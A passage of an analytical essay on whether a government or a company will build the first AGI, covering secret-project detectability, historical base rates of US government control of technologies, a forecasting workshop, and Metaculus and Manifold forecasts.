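|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key cryptography (GCHQ) | 1970 | 1976 | 6 years |
| The method now called RSA (GCHQ) | 1973 | 1977 | 4 years |
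| Public key exchange (GCHQ) | 1974 | 1976 | 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis, a way of breaking ciphers (IBM and the NSA) | by 1974 | about 1990 | at least 16 years |
| A flaw in the original SHA algorithm (NSA) | by 1995 | 1998 | about 3 years |

The 16-year case comes from Don Coppersmith, who helped design an American encryption standard at IBM. In 1994 he revealed that his team had known about differential cryptanalysis 20 years earlier and had kept quiet after discussions with the NSA. IBM and the NSA therefore shared the secret. The table leaves out any discovery that is still secret, so it may understate the agencies' lead.

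GCHQ made little use of its discovery of public-key cryptography, partly because 1970s computers were too slow for it. The academics and the companies they founded did far more to bring it into general use. The British state gained only a small practical advantage from discovering it first and in secret.

The precedent is also weak evidence about AI because in the early 1970s hardly anyone outside governments studied cryptography seriously, and a few mathematicians could make a major discovery with pencil and paper. AI companies now employ most of the leading AI researchers and own most of the computers used in the field. They have also stopped publishing many of their best methods, so a secret laboratory can no longer learn everything by reading papers. When another forum user asked whether the NSA was decades ahead in AI too, the former cryptographer saw no reason to think so, since the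 agency mainly recruited pure mathematicians rather than people who could build AI systems.

### What a hidden project would need

A secret project could start with fewer chips than OpenAI has, because it wouldn't have to serve customers. A reasonable minimum is the roughly 620,000 H100 equivalents that SpaceX had at the end of 2025, although better algorithms could lower that minimum.

The NSA's Utah site falls far short of this. Its power supply of about 65 megawatts could run about 65,000 H100 equivalents, at roughly one kilowatt each including cooling. That is less than 4 percent of what OpenAI was using in December 2025. The agency also couldn't hide the site, since journalists were writing about it years before it opened.

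**Chips.** A buyer can hide a large number of chips. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted AI chips into China in 2024. Epoch's ownership figures imply that nearly a quarter of the world's AI chips belong to owners other than the five largest American companies and the Chinese firms. That is probably about three million H100 equivalents or more. Well-known businesses, including SpaceX, own many of these, but counting sales can't rule out a hidden American project with 620,000 of them.

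China would have found it much harder to hide a project of this size, because the project would have needed most of the AI chips that Chinese companies own or an enormous supply of smuggled ones. DeepSeek and Alibaba would have noticed the shortage.

The project would need about 620 megawatts of electricity, more than half the output of a large nuclear reactor. Satellites can photograph the substations, power lines and rows of cooling equipment it would have to build. Epoch AI monitors the largest data centres using satellite pictures and building permits, and estimates their power partly from the cooling equipment on their roofs. Harris and Harris's specialists also thought such power use impossible to hide.

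In a public search, Pilz and colleagues found at most a fifth of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, even though most owners had no reason to hide their machines. Intelligence agencies would find more, because they have better satellites and can tap communications. A state could make a project harder to find by dividing it among a dozen sites of about 50 megawatts, each of which would look like an ordinary data centre, but the sites would need very fast connections between them.

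A government can hide what a data centre does more easily than it can hide the building. In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity for US government customers, including those with secret and top-secret work. Once complete, this capacity could support roughly twice the minimum considered here. Although the buildings would be publicly known, few people would know whether the computers inside were analysing satellite pictures or training a frontier model.

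If a secret project hired a few hundred leading researchers, their absence elsewhere could reveal it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Today the departure of even one prominent AI researcher is reported within hours. A government could reduce this risk by recruiting less famous people or, if it had access to a good enough model, by letting AI systems do much of the research.

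**Data** would be the easiest requirement to hide. Anyone can download a huge archive of public web pages, and intelligence agencies have private collections that companies lack. But modern training also uses difficult tasks written by specialists, and paying thousands of specialists would attract attention. The project could instead train on the answers of companies' models, but a company might detect this, as Anthropic says it did with MiniMax.

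Money is a smaller obstacle for the United States than it seems, because its intelligence agencies spend more than $100 billion a year, most of it on programmes they don't describe. The government kept the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites, officially secret for 31 years, until 1992. But matching the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026 would take up to half of the intelligence budget, and other agencies would notice the cuts.

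A secret project has to hide all of these signs at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its chips, electricity, researchers and data each have a 50 percent chance of escaping notice for two years. If those chances were independent, the whole project would have about a 6 percent chance of staying hidden that long. They aren't independent, because one good cover story could explain both the chips and the electricity, so the project's chance might be higher.

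A project may also be secret from the public but known to a rival government. The Manhattan Project was hidden from most Americans, including Harry Truman while he was vice president, but Soviet spies were working inside it. A modern project might stay out of the newspapers for years while Chinese intelligence knew about it. The lack of public evidence therefore makes a large hidden project unlikely, but doesn't rule it out.

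### Using a company's model in secret

A state can get much of the benefit of a hidden project by using a company's model for secret work, and there is good evidence that the United States does this. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic can't directly see how the military uses the model and has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy, which restricts the military only by contract.

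A government doesn't become a rival developer by secretly using a company's model. If Anthropic trained an AGI and the Pentagon ran a private copy, Anthropic would still have built it first. The case would be less clear if officials took an unfinished model and trained it further until it became an AGI. The state would then have built the first one, but from a company's work.

The dispute with Anthropic is evidence against a secret military model as good as Claude. Hegseth told the company that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", and threatened to compel Anthropic to supply it. He would have had less reason to make that threat if the military already had an equally good model with no restrictions. If we start with a 5 percent chance that it had one, and assume that a department with such a model would be a fifth as likely to make the threat as a department without one, the chance falls to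 about 1 percent. It should fall by less if Hegseth might have made the threat to protect the secret.

Even after the dispute, the government was discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model in several sensitive areas, according to Judge Lin's order. That is much more likely if the government depends on companies for its best models than if it has secretly overtaken them.

### When a company keeps quiet

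Companies have secrets too, and theirs may be harder to detect because people expect them to run large data centres. OpenAI finished training an early version of GPT-4 in August 2022 but didn't release the model until March 2023. When it released ChatGPT in November 2022, it already had a considerably better model. At METR's latest doubling time, a seven-month delay would now mean that public models had time horizons only about a quarter as long as those of the newest internal models.

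Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly have unreleased models that are ahead of their public ones, so a similar delay in release is plausible for AGI. A company might want to test the system, fear that thieves would target it, or use it to improve its successor before rivals knew what was possible. It might also avoid calling the system AGI, because an announcement would invite the government to intervene. It could do this without lying, since people disagree about the definition.

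The June executive order wouldn't necessarily reveal such a system. A developer can ask officials to assess a model that is still under development, but the 30 days of early access come before a planned release to trusted partners and would never begin if a company planned no release. A California law that took effect in January 2026 went further by requiring the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, though the companies wrote those summaries themselves.

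Employees are probably the best source of information about a hidden project. Hundreds of people would know about an important new model, and staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have already told journalists about their worries. An AGI that only a few people recognised as AGI could stay secret for longer, especially if the company limited access to it.

A company's secrecy also makes a takeover less likely, because officials can't take charge of a system they don't know about. A company that kept its first AGI secret for six months could spend that time using it for its own research before any government could decide what to do with it. With a voluntary framework and company-hired auditors, the US government might still learn about the first AGI from a newspaper.

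## Historical base rates and current forecasts

Nobody knows how often governments take control of AGI projects, because no such project has clearly succeeded yet. The usual substitute is a base rate, or how often something happened in comparable past cases. One researcher counted how often the US government had controlled important new technologies to get a starting estimate of its chance of controlling the first AGI.

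### Counting past technologies

The count uses Bill Anderson-Samways's list, which has the equivalent of 27.5 technologies from 1886 to 2023. He chose technologies that resemble AGI in at least one of three ways: they spread through the whole economy, as computers did, they were ambitious goals of a serious scientific field, or they have both peaceful and military uses.

Government control again means that the US government made at least half of the important decisions, here just before the first successful version. Joint projects with a company or another country qualify if they meet the same threshold. Most technologies score 1 (government control) or 0 (no government control). The car (1886) and the laser (1960) score 0, and the first synthetic virus (2002) scores 1. The electronic computer (1943) scores a third because several groups developed it under different arrangements.

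| Technologies | Cases | Controlled by the US government | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
| From the world wars and the Cold War | 15.5 | 5.37 | 35% |
| From peacetime | 12 | 2.33 | 19% |
| Costly | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Cheaper | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

A technology counts as costly if it took up as large a share of the economy as a project costing more than $1 billion would today. The researcher didn't know whether the final push to AGI would be costly, but thought costly cases deserved a bit more weight because current AI research is expensive. Counting each costly case three times gives 9 + 4.7 = 13.7 government-controlled cases out of 24 + 19.5 = 43.5, or about 31 percent.

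Whether to use the wartime or the peacetime rate depends on how relations between the United States and China develop. The researcher used a forecast that gave AGI a 56 percent chance of arriving within ten years. If there is a cold war throughout those ten years and 70 percent of later years are peaceful, the estimate is 0.56 × 35 + 0.44 × 23.8, or about 30 percent. In a more peaceful future, the estimate is about 20 percent.

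These differences are highly uncertain. A simple 95 percent interval around the 28 percent runs from about 15 to 47 percent. If war made no difference, chance would still produce a gap as wide as the one between war and peace more than a third of the time. The gap between costly and cheaper technologies would appear by chance about half the time. If one of the three government successes among costly technologies had gone to someone else, the rate for costly technologies would be 25 percent, almost the same as for cheaper ones.

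Dividing the list into war and peace is nearly the same as dividing it into the years from the First World War to the end of the Cold War and all other years, so something else about that period could explain the difference. The researcher found no clear decline in government control over time, though it peaked around 1945. The American share of research spending among seven large economies fell from about 52 percent in 1961 to 39 percent in 2020, but the seven countries were not the same in both years.

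The list also includes foreign inventions, such as the car Karl Benz patented in Germany, which the US government could not have controlled. Such cases are relevant if the first AGI could come from anywhere. But the leading developers are now American, so a rate based only on American technologies would be more relevant, and probably higher.

The rate for the US government is 28 percent, but the other 72 percent includes universities, foreign governments and independent inventors as well as companies. The study therefore gives no base rate for a company such as Google.

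### Who controlled the aeroplane?

One reader thought the scores were unreliable because the aeroplane scores 0, although Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman were all working for the US government during the Second World War. The researcher replied that Anderson-Samways had scored the Wright brothers, who had no ties to the government when they invented the aeroplane.

The reader answered that by this reasoning AI was already outside government control, since Warren McCulloch, Walter Pitts and Frank Rosenblatt had invented neural networks with little government involvement. The US Navy paid for Rosenblatt's work, which weakens the example. But the researcher accepted the underlying problem, which is that nobody knows whether the decisive step towards AGI will be a scientific breakthrough, a huge increase in scale or a new combination of existing methods. Ideally, someone would score government control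 at each stage of every technology and then decide how much each stage matters for AGI. The researcher hadn't had time to do this.

Counting the Wright brothers as the inventors seems right for the question of who builds AGI first, because they made the first airplane that worked. They also beat Samuel Langley, a scientist to whom the War Department had given $50,000 to build a flying machine. His machine crashed into the Potomac nine days before the Wrights flew.

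The reader's objection about the human genome is harder to answer. Decoding the genome scores 0, although the US government started and directed the Human Genome Project and paid for most of it. The first synthetic virus scores 1, although university scientists made it with DARPA money. A half might be fairest for the genome, since the private company Celera announced its own draft at the same time.

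Changing these scores doesn't alter the result much. If both the aeroplane and the genome scored 1, the government would have controlled 9.7 of the 27.5 technologies, or 35 percent. Adding neural networks to the original list with a score of 0 would lower the rate to 27 percent. Both figures are well inside the 95 percent interval.

The choice of technologies is a bigger problem. As the reader pointed out, the list includes the whole field of nanotechnology as one case and a single kind of virus experiment as another. It leaves out the gene-editing method CRISPR and the F-35 fighter. Someone else could reasonably choose 27 different technologies and get a quite different rate.

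The study's figures on contractors also depend heavily on how workers were classified. Contractors finished only about 22 percent of the technologies the government controlled, and government staff finished the rest. But the researcher counted everyone on the Manhattan Project as government staff, even though companies such as DuPont did much of the work. An American AGI project would probably rely on contractors even more, because the people who know how to train frontier models work for companies.

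### How control changed hands

A single score also leaves out what happens to a technology after its invention. In her Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, Leung (2019) examined how the American state, companies and researchers shared control of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography over several decades. She chose these technologies because, like AI, they had many uses and mattered to both the economy and national security. She divided each technology's history into phases.

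| Technology | Emergence | Commercialisation | Consolidation and conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerospace | 1957–1991 | 1992–2000 | from 2001 |
| Biotechnology | 1953–1979 | 1980–2000 | from 2001 |
| Cryptography | 1970–1980 | 1981–1990 | from 1991 |
| AI | 1956–2012 | from 2013 | not yet reached in 2019 |

In aerospace, the state led from the start. NASA and the Air Force set the goals and funded the work, while companies such as Grumman, which made the lunar lander, built much of the hardware. Private customers became more important after the Cold War. Congress tightened export controls on satellites in 1998 for fear that American companies were helping China improve its rockets.

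University researchers had much more influence over early biotechnology. In 1975 they met at Asilomar, California, and drew up their own safety rules for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. Companies became more powerful after 1980, when the Supreme Court allowed a patent on a living organism and Congress let universities own inventions made with federal money. The government tightened its rules on dangerous microbes after the anthrax attacks of 2001.

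The US government lost much of its control over cryptography. The NSA dominated the field until academics published their own methods in the 1970s and companies began selling them. During the 1990s the government used export controls to try to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad, but it dropped most of them in 2000.

Leung found a common pattern in these histories. The state needs companies for the newest technology, and both pay for research that helps the field grow. As the technology matures, the state tries to stop companies and researchers from passing knowledge and products to foreign adversaries. Three American cases are too few to establish a general rule, and the state doesn't always succeed, as the cryptography case shows.

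Her predictions for AI have held up well, though. In 2019 she expected the state to press AI companies harder to serve national defence, and to use export controls to gain influence over the technology. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the export-control directive of June 2026 fit these predictions. She also expected some companies to sell AI to the state with little friction, as several now do.

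Her phases suggest a reason to lower the 28 percent when estimating who will build AGI. The US government built the atomic bomb and reached the Moon when no company had a commercial reason to try. By her dates, companies have been commercialising AI since 2013, giving them years to gather researchers and computers. The same pattern makes government control more likely after a company has built AGI, because the state usually tries to restrict a mature technology that matters to its security.

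### A workshop on a government project

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour online workshop in 2025 in which six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy tried to combine historical evidence with knowledge of the current situation. They estimated the chance that a project led by the US government would build the first AI system able to make leading teams' research on algorithms ten times as fast, assuming that someone in the United States would develop this system by the end of 2035.

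A project counted as government-led only if the government both decided when to start and stop training and received the finished model. A company could still do all the technical work. Participants first made estimates alone, then saw one another's reasons and a set of historical data, discussed their disagreements and gave final answers.

The average answer was 34 percent, with forecasters averaging 28 percent and policy experts 40 percent. Participants also gave a range that they were 90 percent sure would contain the answer of a perfectly rational, fully informed forecaster. On average, this range ran from 11 to 61 percent.

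| Form of government-led project | Probability |
|---|---|
| Several laboratories that the government coordinates | 14% |
| One private contractor that agrees to do the work | 9% |
| A government laboratory from start to finish | 4% |
| A company project that the government nationalises partway through | 4% |
| A company that the government legally compels to do the work | 3% |

The participants also gave a 46 percent chance that the Defense Department or an intelligence agency would control a successful government-led project. Multiplying the two averages gives about a 16 percent chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control the first such system, if it is American. This includes the NSA and CIA, so the figure for the Defense Department alone should be lower.

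The historical data covered 35 American technologies in five overlapping groups. The government led 23 percent of AI developments, 40 percent of general-purpose technologies, 57 percent of technologies with both peaceful and military uses, 63 percent of ambitious scientific projects and 78 percent of the most expensive projects. A statistical model that treated each group as equally relevant gave a 59 percent chance of a government-led project, with a 90 percent interval from 21 to 88 percent.

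This is twice the 28 percent from the other study, though the two counts share several kinds of technology. The figure is higher partly because the workshop's organisers left out foreign inventions and added the largest projects in American history, many of which only a government would have wanted to pay for. The choice of comparison affects the estimate more than the arithmetic does. Someone who thinks AGI is mainly a very expensive project would start at 78 percent, while someone who thinks it is mainly the next step in AI would start at 23 percent.

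Eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates slightly after seeing these figures. Their first estimates accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in their final ones. They evidently trusted their knowledge of current AI development more than the historical average.

Four participants thought the government would rather support private companies than lead the work, and four thought AI might advance too fast for it to organise a project in time. Three expected the government to acquire such a system only after a company had built it. But three said competition with China could force the government to act. One pointed out that the historical data contained no example of nationalisation.

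The experts' backgrounds may have raised the average. They had worked for the Defense Department, the CIA, IARPA, an Energy Department laboratory and the public-sector divisions of AI companies, so government projects may have come to mind easily. Only 11 of the 26 people invited came. The workshop also took place before the AI progress of 2026. AI has advanced quickly and no public government project has started, so by the participants' own argument about speed, their estimate should be lower now.

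### Forecasts about governments

Metaculus, a website that scores people on the accuracy of their predictions, has collected forecasts on the same subject for years. Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (2021) asks whether that group will be part of a government project. In October 2024 the typical forecast was 10 percent, and the middle half ran from 6 to 15 percent. MaxR, a Metaculus user, asked the same question about a university. The table gives these and related forecasts, with the number of forecasters in brackets where available.

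| Builder of the first AGI | October 2024 | October 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a government project | 10% (90) | 11.2% (94) | 11% (97) |
| Part of a for-profit corporation | 89% | – | 87% (129) |
| Part of a nonprofit corporation | 10% | – | – |
| Part of a university | 4% (92) | – | – |

The October 2024 figures add up to 113 percent, but they come from separate questions whose categories can overlap. OpenAI, for example, was then a company controlled by a nonprofit. Overlap can't explain why, in late 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a nationalised organisation a 12 percent chance of developing the first AGI, slightly more than they gave a government project of any kind. Nationalised organisations should be only one part of that larger group. Different people answered the two questions, though, so a difference of a few percentage points means very little.

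Forecasters give governments slightly better odds when the milestone is more demanding. Metaculus' *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023) concerns AI that changes the world roughly as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In July 2025 forecasters gave a government a 15 percent chance of developing it first and a for-profit company 76 percent. A later milestone would give governments more time to start competing, though the difference could also come from which forecasters took part.

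Many forecasters seem to expect a large AGI project to begin before AGI arrives. In October 2025, the median answer to *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* (Anthony, 2020) was November 2027. By mid-2026, according to Metaculus, it had moved to February 2028, and the median date for the first general AI system was November 2030. Yet forecasters give governments only an 11 percent chance of building AGI. These forecasts are compatible if such a project would mostly pay companies to do the work, or would start too late to overtake them.

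Traders on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, were more confident that such a project would start. In July 2025, *[Carlini questions] US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project* gave a 77 percent chance that the United States or China would have one by 2030. Only about seven people had traded, and a single government investment of $10 billion in an AI project would count as one. This is about a fifth of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026, so a government could meet the condition without becoming a serious competitor.

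### Forecasts about companies

Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) asks forecasters to divide 100 percent among named companies and an "other" category. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has been the favourite in each reading considered here.

| Developer | October 2025 | November 2025 | Early June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 32.7% | 35.2% | 33.1% |
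| OpenAI | 23.2% | 21.5% | 21.6% |
| Anthropic | 18.0% | 17.7% | 26.4% |
| Forecasters | 58 | 61 | 78 |

Metaculus forecasters gave Anthropic a 17.7 percent chance in November 2025, and by June 2026 they ranked it ahead of OpenAI. Its rise fits the progress of its models. Alphabet's position is more surprising, because Google's models were not clearly the best for most of this period. Forecasters may have given it credit for its chips, its profits and its ability to catch up, much as Goetz did around 2013.

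The June figures are already out of date. Since then, Google has missed its planned launch of Gemini 3.5 Pro, Hassabis has stopped running Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has set a record on Epoch's index. New forecasts would probably put Alphabet's chances lower and Anthropic's higher. Alphabet owns a share of Anthropic, but that wouldn't count as building AGI.

The favourite differs between play-money markets. In November 2025, *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* gave OpenAI and Microsoft 29 percent, Google 24 percent, Anthropic 12 percent and a government or group of governments 9 percent. At about the same time, The Information found that Google DeepMind was the favourite in two Manifold markets.

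Traders in the market *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* gave only 0.7 percent to universities, independent researchers and nonprofits together. That group would include MIRI, the small institute in the 2013 debate. They gave 10 percent to companies not on the list.

Forecasters on Metaculus also think new companies could become leaders in AI. In June 2026, they gave a 49.8 percent chance that no more than one new laboratory would become a leader before 2030 and within two years of its founding, which leaves about an even chance of two or more. Only 41 people had answered, and a new laboratory could join the leaders without being the first to build AGI.

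The Manifold market *In 2028, will traditional Big Tech be clearly ahead of AI-specific companies* compares large technology companies directly with specialised AI companies. In September 2025, it gave the large companies a 31 percent chance of being clearly ahead. But it counts anything developed inside DeepMind as the work of a specialised company, even though Google owns DeepMind. The market could therefore resolve against the large companies even if Gemini were the best model in 2028 and Google built AGI first.

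### Why 30 percent and 11 percent can both be reasonable

The base rate of about 30 percent is for government control, while Metaculus' 11 percent is for a government developing AGI, so both could be right. If a government has an 11 percent chance of building AGI, and a 20 percent chance of controlling the important decisions when a company builds it instead, its chance of control is 11 + 0.2 × 89, or about 29 percent. The 20 percent is only an illustration, but it doesn't seem absurd after the events of June 2026.

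The workshop's estimates show the same effect. Of its 34 percentage points, 23 are for groups of laboratories or a willing contractor. People would disagree about whether a model trained by a company under contract was a government project or a corporate one. Only 8 points are for a government laboratory or a nationalised project, which is fairly close to Metaculus's 11 percent.

Forecasters also know that private companies lead now, which a historical average doesn't take into account. For this to lower an estimate from 30 to 11 percent, a private lead now has to be about three and a half times as likely if somebody other than a government will build AGI first as if a government will. That seems a fairly modest adjustment, and it shouldn't be enormous, because governments sometimes start late. The United States had no full-scale atomic bomb project in 1941 and used the bomb in 1945.

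However, the 28 percent base rate covers only the US government, while the Metaculus question includes projects by China and every other state. The forecast for the US government alone must be below 11 percent, so the real disagreement is somewhat larger than the gap between the two numbers.

### How far to trust the forecasts

Fewer than 100 people produced most of these figures, and some markets had only a handful of traders. The question of whether governments will nationalise particular AI companies before 2030 had three forecasters when Metaculus listed it in June 2026. Old forecasts can also remain in the totals. Between October 2024 and mid-2026, the number of people forecasting a government project rose only from 90 to 97. Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts, but this helps only if enough people return to update theirs.

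Forecasters have little reason to work hard on questions that may not be settled for decades. The government question closes in 2039 and is due to be resolved by the end of 2099, although the arrival of AGI could settle it sooner. The company question stays open until 2075. Markets that pay real money give forecasters a stronger reason to be accurate, but the examples The Information described were about announcements. In late 2025, traders on Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11 to 15 percent chance of announcing AGI during 2026. A company might announce AGI for publicity before building it, or build it without announcing it.

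People may also disagree about who built strong AI first. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any national government publicly declare that Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) has* (2025) avoided this problem by asking only what officials would say. A statement by an American official that "OpenAI has achieved AGI" would have counted even if most experts disagreed, but an announcement of "superintelligence" that did not use the term AGI would not have counted.

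The Manifold market that had OpenAI as favourite has a different solution to the problem. If nobody has revealed human-level AGI by 2030, it will pay out on whichever organisation has made the most progress. Traders who think AGI is decades away can still bet on OpenAI because they expect it to lead in 2029, so the market's prices are partly forecasts of who will lead then rather than who will eventually build AGI.

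Forecasters also make mistakes when predicting less than a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that they underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, but overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering. The best score on the software test rose from 72 percent to 81 percent by the end of the year, while the median forecast was 88 percent. People forecasting the first AGI don't have the clear test or the known date that these forecasters had.
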